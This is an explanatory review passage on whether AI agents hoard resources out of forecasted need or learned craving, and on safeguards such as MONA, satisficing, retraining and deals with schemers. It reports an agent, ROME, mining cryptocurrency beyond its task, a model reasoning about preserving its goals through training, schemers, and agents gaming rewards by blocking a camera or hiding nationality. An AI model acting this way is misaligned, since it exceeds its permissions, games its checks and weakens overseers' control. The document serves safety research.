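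A craving for the quantity, or for the points that came from adding to it, might explain the growing additions, but not why they rose by exactly five so regularly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have been copying the pattern of its own earlier actions, which it could see in the conversation. They also consider a learned tendency to maximise, difficulty in combining several goals, and a gradual shift in the model's internal state, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right. The task doesn't require a record of past actions, so hiding that record would be a useful way to test for copying. If the model then kept the quantity near 100, copying would be the likely cause.

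In another task, the model divided ten units per step between two stores, each of which gave smaller returns as it grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first store for about 90 steps, until it held 1,076 units and the other held 154. By the scoring formula, the last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned about 6.3 in the other store. Telling the models to balance the stores improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

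### Betting until the money runs out

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models would stop playing a losing game. Each model started with $100 and could bet on a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average. A player who knew the odds and wanted to keep as much money as possible should have stopped at once.

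With fixed $10 bets, the models went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When they could choose any bet from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% to 72%. Larger bets did not fully explain the effect. In a follow-up with one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake once and kept it, but in 85% when it chose again after every round.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, not to claim that the models have a learned craving. The pattern of bets also counts against the simple account that winning strengthens betting as food strengthens lever-pressing. When models could choose how much to bet, the share of their money they staked rose by 28% after a win and 58% after a loss. The shrinking balance after a loss explains only a small part of this difference, since it raised the share by 10% when bets were fixed.

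Asking models to set their own profit goal nearly doubled bankruptcies in a second game, from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their goals during play in almost half of these games, compared with 11–17% without the request. An agent that raises its target whenever it gets close could keep accumulating endlessly, even if it started with a modest aim. But explicitly telling models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies from flexible betting. Hsee's participants likewise earned fewer surplus jokes when they first thought about how many they wanted.

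Lee and colleagues also changed the internal states of two models directly. They calculated the difference between the states behind bold and cautious bets. When they added this difference to a model's state while it was choosing, the model bet more. The difference therefore influences betting, but it could represent an estimate of the odds, a liking for risk or a desire for money.

### Do models value means as means?

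In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the choices models made when asked to pick between two outcomes, rather than the actions of agents. From thousands of choices, they estimated each outcome's utility, a number that represents how strongly the model prefers it. They then tested whether models value some situations for what those situations lead to.

Each test had two starting situations and two final outcomes. Suppose the first start leads to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 to the model and the bad one 0, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the outcome values that best explained all four of a model's preferences, and measured the remaining error. The error was smaller for more capable models. It stayed large when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead, so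 the good fit did not come merely from a flexible formula.

This is direct evidence that models' stated preferences can have an instrumental structure, but it doesn't show that the models calculate consequences when they choose. Cached values can have the same structure, because experience brings them close to the reward an agent can expect. A language model might similarly have learned from text that a promotion is good, without working out what it would lead to.

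Mazeika and colleagues also compared models' preferences among outcomes with how much power each outcome would give an AI. Models at all capability levels moderately favoured non-coercive power, while more capable models tended to disfavour coercive power. These correlations don't show whether a model prefers an outcome for the power itself or for something else that comes with it.

### Which studies changed the cause?

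None of these model studies ran any of the three tests from animal research in full. Some changed a related condition, and only one changed past reinforcement.

| Study | Change to future need | Change to past reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Azarm and colleagues | Added a threat tied to the pass rate | None |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Removed energy sources, which also changed present conditions | None |
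| Pihlakas and Kuriakose | None, since too much was harmful throughout | None |
| Lee and colleagues | None, though they changed goals and betting rules | None |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Changed the assumed links between means and ends | None |
| Jiao and colleagues | None | Trained a model to maximise its payoff in one game |

In the last study, *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or gain at the other's expense. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to exploit it. After training, it also made more selfish choices than before in other tasks, including one about dividing money.

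Because the researchers compared the same model before and after training, they have good evidence that reinforcement caused the change, but they didn't test what the change was. Training may have given the model a craving for payoffs as an end, or taught it to behave like a selfish person. To test for a craving, they could have told both versions that the points no longer counted and checked whether the trained one still tried to collect them.

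Such experiments are easy in one respect with language models, because an experimenter can save an agent halfway through a job, make two copies with exactly the same history, and tell only one that the job will end early. If the informed copy stops gathering computing power and the other continues, the agent's forecast of how long the job would last affected its behavior. If both continue, the experimenter still has to rule out two other explanations. The informed copy may not have believed what it was told, or it may have been acting on an outdated cached value, which the experimenter can check by resuming training.

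Unlike a rat, a model may treat an announcement such as "the job ends in an hour" as a hint to stop gathering supplies, and obey it without recalculating anything. It would be better to let the agent discover the change itself, for instance in a calendar it has to read anyway.

An agent's written reasoning is useful but partial evidence. Opus 4.6's remark about reaching 70% is some evidence because its behaviour also changed with the threat. GPT-4o's remarks about survival are weaker evidence because one sentence about a game removed most of the attacks while leaving the energy shortage in place. Good behaviour is also ambiguous. In work on models that pursue whatever their grader rewards, OpenAI warns that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. An agent that takes only what it needs might still have a craving that another task or a reviewer's presence hides.

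### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

One of the best-known cases of resource-seeking by an AI agent happened by accident and involved ROME, an open-source language-model agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how they used reinforcement learning to train ROME to complete programming and other computer tasks.

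Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the team to a burst of security violations from its training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder. But the violations recurred and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent itself had started the steps that led to the suspicious traffic. It had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency (earn digital money by performing calculations).

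None of this was part of the tasks or needed to complete them. The team concluded that such actions could arise spontaneously during reinforcement learning. The report's description of the incident includes no plan to earn money and quotes no reasoning by the agent about it, although some press accounts claimed that ROME had planned to earn money to pay for its task. The report also doesn't specify where the proceeds went or how many episodes involved mining.

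The report calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects", which leaves the motive unclear, because something instrumental is a means to a goal and a side effect need not be. Mining produces a resource in the ordinary sense, but nobody has shown that ROME wanted that resource.

If ROME was acting on a forecast, its mining should have depended on what it expected to do with the money. It should have mined more in tasks where money would help and stopped when the team supplied whatever the money was for. The logs might also show it saving the proceeds in an account it could reach, or looking for something to buy. On the reported facts, mining would have been a poor way to fund the task. The team gave each task its own sandbox, so the agent probably had little chance to spend what it earned, and mining used up processors without helping it finish.

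Training could have reinforced the mining even if it wasn't useful. The training system scored whole episodes, so an agent that mined and also passed its tests could have received a high reward, which might have strengthened both kinds of action. To check this, the team could compare the rewards of episodes with and without mining, and see whether mining became more common after high-scoring ones. It could also train a copy from an earlier saved version while withholding reward from every episode that included mining. If the habit came from reinforcement, the copy should mine less. To show that the agent had come to want money for its own sake, the team would also have to test whether it still mined when the money had no possible use.

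The remaining possibility is undirected exploration. An agent tries many different actions during reinforcement learning, and a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people use powerful computers. It might start a familiar sequence of cryptocurrency mining commands without wanting the result. If so, incidents should be rare, varied and unrelated to the task's needs, and the agent should make little effort to keep or use the proceeds. Mining takes several coordinated steps, so the actions can't have been completely random, but a model can reproduce a common procedure without having a goal of its own.

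The team found no clear pattern in when the violations occurred, and the alerts were of several kinds. This fits exploration somewhat better than a habit that reinforcement was steadily strengthening. But this evidence is weak, because a habit tied to certain tasks would also look irregular if those tasks came up at irregular times.

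## Which of the two does training tend to produce?

The training that produced ROME may have reinforced its cryptocurrency mining, but nobody set out to make it want money. Researchers have tested whether a designer who cares only about what a resource helps to achieve should still make an agent want the resource for its own sake. They gave simulated agents thousands of different wants and measured how well the agents did with each.

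### The search for the best thing to want

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two scores that designers usually treat as one. Fitness measures how well an agent's life goes by the standard that finally matters, which for an animal is reproductive success. Reward is the internal signal that the agent learns from. They looked for the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness:

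$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn at random, $h$ is the history of an agent that lives there and learns from the reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The definition does not require the best reward function to resemble fitness.

In one experiment, agents lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one point of fitness for each step it wasn't hungry, and each meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added no fitness and mattered only because a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step.

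Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. All those that beat the best reward based on fitness alone penalised thirst. In the best of them, a hungry agent received −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it wasn't. The size of this gap mattered a lot, because agents penalised too heavily for thirst stayed hydrated but didn't eat often enough.

The thirst penalty probably helped because these agents were model-free. A model-free agent rewarded only for food learns to value a drink only after value has propagated back from the meal through all the moves across the grid. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately.

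*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes in more detail a second experiment, in which agents came to want something that had no immediate use. Agents had to open boxes to get food, but in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agents' 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a half-open box more attractive to a hungry agent than boxes in any other state. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to find and open empty boxes. This strong drive would have seemed useless to anyone who watched only that half, but it left the agents ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

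Singh and colleagues contrast this drive with the potential-based bonuses that Ng and colleagues devised. Those bonuses lose their influence as the agent learns, so with them the agent might have stopped opening boxes before doing so became useful. A drive that is part of the reward function does not fade.

These wants aren't learned cravings in the strict sense, because the agents had them from the first step. The search over reward functions acted as evolution, and each agent then learned within its own lifetime. But a developer who tries several reward bonuses and keeps the one that gives the best results is running a small search of the same kind. That search can, for good reasons, produce an agent that wants a means for its own sake, even though rewarding a means can also keep a capable agent pursuing it instead of the goal.

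### What foresight replaces

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how the benefit of a built-in want depends on how far ahead an agent can plan. Their agent was a simulated bird that looked for worms in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. It could see the worm and planned by predicting the results of its actions up to a fixed number of steps ahead. From some places, it had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. A bird that plans three steps ahead when the worm is six steps away predicts no reward from any action, so it moves at random.

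For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for actions that the bird hadn't recently tried in the same place. At depth 0 the mixture made no difference, because the bird didn't plan. At depth 8 or more, a bird rewarded only for eating behaved optimally. At the depths in between, the reward for untried actions helped a great deal, and sometimes a bird with it did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further ahead. The reward made the bird search systematically until it was close enough to a worm to plan the rest of the way.

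The same logic applies to the warehouse robots' battery packs, although the bird wanted novelty rather than a resource. Suppose a robot with a fresh two-hour pack can foresee only one hour. Before a ten-hour shift, it sees no benefit in taking spares, so it stops after two hours. The designer could credit it with 0.2 points for each of the first four spares. Picking one up takes a minute, which loses the robot a sixth of a crate, or about 0.17 points. The robot therefore takes four spares and works the whole shift. If an engineer then extends its foresight to ten hours, it will take the four spares without any credit, so the built-in want no longer changes what it does.

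Better planning would not necessarily remove a want the agent already had. Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth, so they did not test whether deepening one bird's planning would change its taste for novelty. If the far-sighted robot keeps the designer's credit, it will still take four spares before a one-hour shift because each one yields a small net reward, even though it predicts that it won't use them.

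If an agent is drawn to packs by an outdated cached value, a better planner can work out that the pack is useless and override the attraction. If the agent wants packs as an end, better planning mostly helps it get them. Further training might still weaken that want if surplus packs reduce reward and the agent sometimes leaves them on the shelf, which gives training an alternative to strengthen. A designer could also change the reward function. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis study how to improve the reward function using experience from the agent's own lifetime. Such a method could in principle reduce a want as the need for it shrank.

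Planning further ahead also doesn't help an agent whose model of the world is wrong. In another version of the worm experiment, the bird could plan without a limit but could see the worm only when it stood on the same square. Its model didn't track where it had already looked, so it kept expecting worms in places where it had once eaten. Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, birds that moved at random ate about 61, and birds with the best mixture of rewards ate about 409. A bird that remembered where it had searched would have needed the additional rewards less. In a related comparison, such a bird found about 50% more worms than the best bird without this ability.

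Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about how many descendants it has. An agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as eating and sex.

An agent can also use good predictions to decide when to stop gathering. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) trained agents to gather from patches that yielded less the longer an agent stayed. After $n$ steps in a patch, the reward per step was $30e^{-0.01n}$. An agent should leave once another step would yield less than its average reward per step over the whole cycle, including travel between patches. It should therefore stay for 57 steps if the next patch is 20 steps away, and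 for 86 steps if it is 50 steps away.

Fonseca and colleagues found that agents with a learned model of their surroundings came to follow this rule, and they credit the ability to anticipate rather than reward maximisation alone. All the agents worked for the same reward, but the two model-free agents also used different learning algorithms and networks, so they differed from the others in more than the ability to anticipate.

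### Planners from model-free training

The terms "model-free" and "model-based" describe how the training algorithm works, and the trained network may work differently. Model-free training therefore does not necessarily produce cravings, and model-based training does not necessarily produce forecasts.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang and colleagues used a model-free method to train a recurrent network on a two-stage choice task like the one Dolan and Dayan describe. A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next. After training, they froze the network's connections, but it still adjusted its choices as results came in, following the pattern that psychologists treat as a sign of model-based choice.

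Behaviour alone can mislead, as the work on ravens showed, so it helps to look inside an agent's network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They could read from the network's internal states where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. When they altered those states, the network followed the altered plan. An agent like this could gather a resource because it foresaw needing it, even though it was trained only by reinforcement.

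Rothschild makes a compatible point about deep learning in general. Networks learn mostly by gradually correcting errors, but their abilities also depend on designs far more elaborate than early theorists of association imagined. Knowing the learning rule is therefore not enough to know how the trained system chooses.

Language models have another source of motives in pretraining, when they learn to predict text by people who save for retirement, gamble, show off their wealth or despise it. A model could reproduce any of these attitudes, much as Masumori and Ikegami think models pick up survival habits. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that pretraining still influences models substantially after reinforcement learning. One reason is that a model may never try some of the behaviour that would have earned more reward, so reinforcement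 learning can't strengthen it.

Some evidence suggests that text can instil a tendency of this sort. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, cites a preliminary experiment in which models trained on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a higher score) became more inclined to cheat this way. Extending this result to money is an inference. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on texts that express different attitudes to money, then check whether the copies differed in how much money they gathered when it had no use.

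### How a resource could become a final goal

Reinforcement learning on many tasks might teach agents to pursue resources for their own sake. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of getting more of them.

The argument is stronger than it may look, because more varied training doesn't obviously solve the problem. Kokotajlo describes a network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right. When researchers moved the cheese, the network went past it towards the corner. Training on mazes with cheese in other places would have corrected that mistake. But resources are useful in most tasks, so varying the tasks doesn't separate resources from reward in the same way.

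Kokotajlo wrote the forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of very capable AI. He includes a drive to accumulate resources, which began because resources were useful, among the goals that a future system called Agent-3 might have. He gave a 50% chance that goals of this kind, or other stand-ins for reward, would feature prominently in the system's behaviour. Two colleagues gave 80% and 50%. These are personal judgements about an imaginary system, and they cover many goals besides resources. Kokotajlo also notes the objection that useful means, such as resources, are a rather specific subset of the stand-ins a system could learn.

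A more basic difficulty is that an agent that wants resources only as a means would also gather them whenever a task required it. It would do better on tasks that didn't require them, because it wouldn't waste effort gathering them. It is therefore unclear why training would favour the craving.

According to Kokotajlo, the agent at first reasons from its task to the resources it needs. But this reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it until the agent pursues resources without it.

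A small calculation shows when this could happen. Suppose an agent loses 1 point if it goes without extra computing power on a task that needs it, and 0.05 points if it fetches the power needlessly. One agent always fetches it. Another first checks whether the task needs it, and loses 0.02 points per task for the time this takes. If 90% of tasks need the extra power, the first agent loses an average of 0.005 points per task, so it scores higher than the agent that checks. If only 30% of tasks need it, the first agent loses an average of 0.035 points and scores lower. The two agents score the same when 60% of tasks need it.

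A smaller penalty for planning also shifts the balance toward forecasting. If working out the need carries a penalty of only 0.001 points, always fetching is better only when more than 98% of tasks need the extra power. Capable planners would then have less reason to rely on a blanket attraction, much as Sorg and colleagues' far-sighted birds did not benefit from a taste for novelty.

Even when training favours an agent that always fetches a resource, the agent might not want it as an end. Alex Turner has argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than becoming the trained agent's aim. These computations need not include any thought of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow his example of a robot that has learned to grab rubbish whenever rubbish appears near the centre of its view. A robot trained on battery packs could likewise learn to reach towards any pack in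 sight, but it wouldn't go looking for packs when the usual aisle was blocked. Turner's argument weakens the inference from "this resource led to reward" to "the agent now wants this resource". It doesn't rule that inference out, because a goal could be among the computations that training strengthens.

### Selection before and after reward

Mallen and Shlegeris try to bring these possibilities into one framework, the behavioural selection model. They define a cognitive pattern as any computation inside an AI system that influences what the system does. Training gives more influence to patterns whose actions lead to reward. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. To judge how much influence a motivation will have once the system is deployed, they draw a causal diagram that runs from the system's actions through reward to that influence.

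A desire for resources can enter this diagram in two places. For example, gathering computing power can help a coding agent pass tests that earn it reward, so a goal of gathering it comes before reward in the chain. On its own, this goal would do badly in training, because an agent that only gathered processors would never write any code. The agent also needs other motives, such as wanting the tests to pass.

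An agent that wants to hold power in the long run has reason to score well in training, because developers will keep and use a system that scores well, and only then can it gain power. Its good performance therefore serves a forecasted need. Mallen and Shlegeris call such an agent a schemer.

The same behaviour in training can come from either goal, or from a collection of narrow drives. The follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that these motives can lead to very different behaviour after training. An agent whose drives suit only its training tasks is unlikely to carry out an elaborate new strategy for gaining power, while an agent that wants long-run power might do so as soon as it has a good opportunity.

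Which motive training produces depends partly on the range of training tasks. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a separate drive for each may be enough. In a new kind of task, an agent with no suitable drive can still do well if it can work out which actions serve a more general goal, and training then strengthens that goal. Training may also favour a general goal because it is simpler for the network to use one goal everywhere. However, narrow drives are faster, since the network doesn't have to reason from a distant goal to the next action.

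There is therefore some reason to expect agents to forecast their needs after varied training and to rely on drives and habits after repetitive training. These expectations don't predict how a particular system will work, and an agent can have a general goal while using quick habits for most of its work. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out that AI systems may change their goals by reflecting on them and may pass goals to one another through a process like human culture, both of which might be important.

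### From plan to craving, and back

Kokotajlo describes how a forecasted need might turn into a learned craving. An agent foresees a need for computing power, acquires some and finishes its task. Training rewards the whole episode, so it strengthens the habit of acquiring computing power along with the agent's other behavior. After enough repetitions, the agent may acquire computing power before working out whether it needs any. Allport called the human version of this last stage functional autonomy.

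The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, and none of the studies described so far followed one agent through every step.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Training without an explicit model produces an agent that plans | Shown in a Sokoban-playing network |
| Reinforcement strengthens actions that lead to reward | Shown in animals and artificial agents |
| An agent keeps seeking a means that has lost its use | Shown in some rats after long training, and in the agent that collected surplus keys |
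| An agent's forecasts drop out while it goes on acquiring a resource | Conjecture for AI agents; the evidence on habits in people is mixed |
| The resource becomes an end that survives further learning | Conjecture |

The surplus keys don't show that a forecasted need became a craving, because nobody established that the agent had ever planned how to use a key. To look for such a change, researchers could train an agent on tasks that require a resource and save a copy at regular intervals. They could then let each copy discover that the resource had become useless. If early copies stopped gathering it at once and later ones carried on, gathering would have stopped depending on the forecast during training. Letting the later copies continue to learn would show whether they carried on only because the value they had learned for the resource was out of date.

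Mallen and Shlegeris mention a related possibility, also conjectural, which they sum up as "the instrumental becomes the terminal". A schemer pursues reward in training only for the sake of power later. If it never meets a situation in training where seeking reward and seeking later power require different actions, the part of the network that represents the later aim serves no function and may decay. The agent's final goal would then be reward itself instead of the goal it had been planning for.

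A learned craving can also lead to resource-seeking based on forecasted needs, since it gives an agent a reason to plan. Planning might even protect the craving, because an agent that expects training to change its goals could act to preserve them.

A finding from October 2026 makes this last idea less remote. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 by reinforcement learning on a large and varied set of simulated workspaces (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The safety organisation Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

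The finding shows that a model can reason about how its actions affect its own training. To preserve a goal, the model would also have to know what earns reward and act on its reasoning, and its actions would have to change what training strengthened. OpenAI warns that a model may recognise an alignment test and still be wrong about which behaviour the test rewards. Near the end of one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI found that some models reasoned about such matters so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether a model thought it was in training at all.

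Apollo's finding does not involve a craving for money or computing power. But if a model with such a craving reasoned this way and succeeded, greater foresight would make the craving harder to train away.

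## Do the two routes call for different safeguards?

A developer who finds an agent taking too much of a resource can guarantee its future supply, shorten its task, cap its budget, make the resource useless, retrain the agent or change its goal. These measures should affect a forecasted need and a learned craving differently. The table lists predictions that follow from the definitions of the two motives. None of the experiments described so far tested the same measures on both kinds of agent.

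| Measure | Forecasted need | Learned craving |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee future supply | Stockpile shrinks as far as the agent trusts the guarantee | A cached value fades with experience; an agent that wants the resource as an end keeps collecting |
| Shorten the task | Need shrinks with the task | Agent has less time to collect but wants no less |
| Cap the budget | Agent gains by evading the cap only if it is below the forecast | Agent gains by evading the cap unless its want has a limit |
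| Remove the resource's use | Agent stops when it learns of the change | Agent continues, at least until it relearns |
| Retrain without rewarding it | Gathering returns when a new task seems to need it | Gathering weakens but may return |
| Change the final goal | Helps if the new goal needs less | Helps only if the craving goes too |

The best evidence is for removing the resource's use, and comes from the devaluation experiments with rats.

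A supply guarantee works only to the extent that the agent trusts it. The program that bought 8 units of computing did so because each missing unit would cost 4 instead of 1. If its supplier promises to provide missing units at the normal price, and the program fully trusts that promise, buying early saves nothing. But if it estimates a 10% chance that the supplier will break the promise, it should still buy 3 units early, and at 50% it should buy 6. A program that values computing as an end would buy as much as before, because it isn't buying to avoid a shortage.

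Changing the final goal may reduce resource-seeking less than expected, since a robot reassigned to mopping floors still needs battery packs. If the robot has learned to crave packs, the craving persists alongside the new goal unless retraining removes it.

### When an unrewarded behaviour comes back

Extinction is the fading of a behaviour when reward no longer follows it. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews evidence that extinction in animals suppresses the original learning without erasing it. The behaviour can return after a delay, after the animal receives the old reward without performing the behaviour, or when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In the simplest model of a cached value, by contrast, the stored number falls to zero and leaves no trace.

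Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever for food in one box, either briefly, to produce goal-directed pressing, or at length, to produce a habit. They made the food nauseating for some of the rats, then let all of them press without reward in a second box until they had almost stopped. When the rats went back to the first box, both kinds of pressing returned. Rats with a habit pressed again even if the food now repelled them.

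Pressing also returned in a third box, but there even the rats with long training pressed less if the food repelled them, so their habit had become goal-directed again. A new setting can therefore revive a behaviour and change what drives it, and a diagnosis made in one setting may not hold in another.

The same review describes a way to keep habits from forming. Rats that could earn food during every 30-second tone formed a habit, while rats that could earn it during only half of the tones stayed goal-directed, even though both groups earned the same number of rewards overall. Copying this as a safeguard against cravings would be risky. Sign-tracking is stronger when food follows a lever cue only half the time, so unpredictable rewards might prevent a habit while strengthening the pull of a cue.

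Extinguished behaviour returns in people too. In *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) had 80 students shoot down planes in a computer game by clicking a key. The key then stopped working and another key worked instead, so the students mostly switched. They went back to clicking the old key more often after a two-day break, and also when the new key stopped working. When both happened, the two effects added together.

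It is sensible to return to an old behaviour when a new one stops working, so the result need not be evidence of a lasting want. But it does suggest that a substitute reward may suppress a behaviour only while the substitute continues. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* (2025) adds that such returns are usually temporary and that continuing the treatment can reverse them.

### Does retraining remove a tendency or hide it?

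In language models, the closest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, then trained the same models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when instructed to format its answers like code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. The model had given none before any of this training.

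That retraining removed most of the problem, leaving a rate of only 0.41%. Mixing good and bad examples in one training set hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22.3% of questions with the coding instruction. In another test, the bad examples were poisonous fish recipes. The model responded normally to a user who felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

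*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had mastered the coding task, so stopping training earlier might prevent it.

None of these models had learned to crave a resource, and they learned from written examples rather than from reward, but the results still suggest how to check an agent that has stopped hoarding. If the developers of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, retrained it to stop, they should test it again on tasks like those during which it began mining. An agent that seeks resources because it forecasts a need for them requires a different check. Retraining it on tasks that require no extra computing doesn't teach it what to do when a task does, so its developers should also test it on jobs where extra computing would help.

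### Shortening the horizon

Developers can shorten an agent's horizon, and so reduce its reasons to stockpile, by giving it smaller tasks. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. A company could tell each of many agents to make one part of training more efficient with a small share of the budget, instead of telling one system to advance AI capabilities. Redwood Research expects the agents to work together less well as a result.

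Developers can also change how far ahead training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action $a$ according to its immediate reward and the rewards that follow later:

$$r(s_t,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k\Big]$$

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replaced the later rewards with an overseer's judgement. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training strengthens an action according to

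$$r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without using the action's actual consequences. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests, even very easy ones, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

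In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

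The third setting was a grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could block the camera with one box, which let it push both boxes in and score twice. It did not learn this trick with MONA, but it did when Farquhar and colleagues trained it to account for rewards further in the future. Cheating also returned in the loan task when they based the overseer's approval on the outcomes of decisions made by a fixed copy of the model, which shows why that approval must not depend on results.

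These experiments did not involve hoarding, but blocking the camera is similar because it takes effort now for a later gain. MONA should likewise prevent training from strengthening pack collection just because the packs proved useful hours later. It could also make cravings less likely, since conditioned reinforcement relies on value passing back from later rewards. However, an overseer who overrates packs would directly reward collecting them. Unlike a potential-based bonus, such approval doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

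MONA does not remove foresight that a model already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still cheat over several steps, even though the training gives it no incentive to. It can also cheat in a single step. The method may reduce performance, because an overseer can't approve of a brilliant move whose point they don't see. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first.

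### Settling for good enough

Developers could also build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any result above some threshold. Turner has argued that satisficers can still favour power, for much the same reason that maximisers do.

In the two-door example, the left door leads to one outcome and the right door to a choice of three. Suppose a satisficer values the four outcomes at 10, 6, 3 and 0 and accepts anything worth at least 5. It picks one of the two acceptable outcomes at random and takes the door that leads to it. Averaged over all 24 ways of assigning the values to the outcomes, it goes right three-quarters of the time, exactly as often as an agent that accepts only the best outcome.

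This depends on the satisficer choosing an outcome at random and then doing whatever it takes to get there. An agent that chooses each action at random behaves very differently. In Turner's example, such a Pac-Man bumps into walls until a ghost eats him.

How much a satisficer acquires also depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. Suppose the program that bought 8 units of computing will now accept any purchase with an expected total cost of 10 or less, which allows anything from 6 to 10 units. If it chooses at random, it still buys 8 on average, but if it always takes the smallest acceptable purchase, it buys 6. Raising the limit to 15 allows anything from 3 to 15 units. A random choice now averages 9 units, more than the cost-minimising program bought, while the smallest acceptable purchase is 3.

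Lower standards therefore reduce resource-seeking only if something else makes the agent prefer modest plans. Training an agent to imitate people who rarely seek much power is one way to create that preference. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another approach, in which agents meet a set of constraints instead of maximising a score. Turner's argument also relies on counting possible goals, so it has the same limits as his earlier theorems.

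### Paying an agent to cooperate

Developers might give an agent some of what it wants instead of restricting it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers agreements with AI systems that secretly work against their developers. Buck Shlegeris's *Linkpost* (2025) summarises the idea as paying such systems to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. A system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse a deal, but a weaker one might have no better option.

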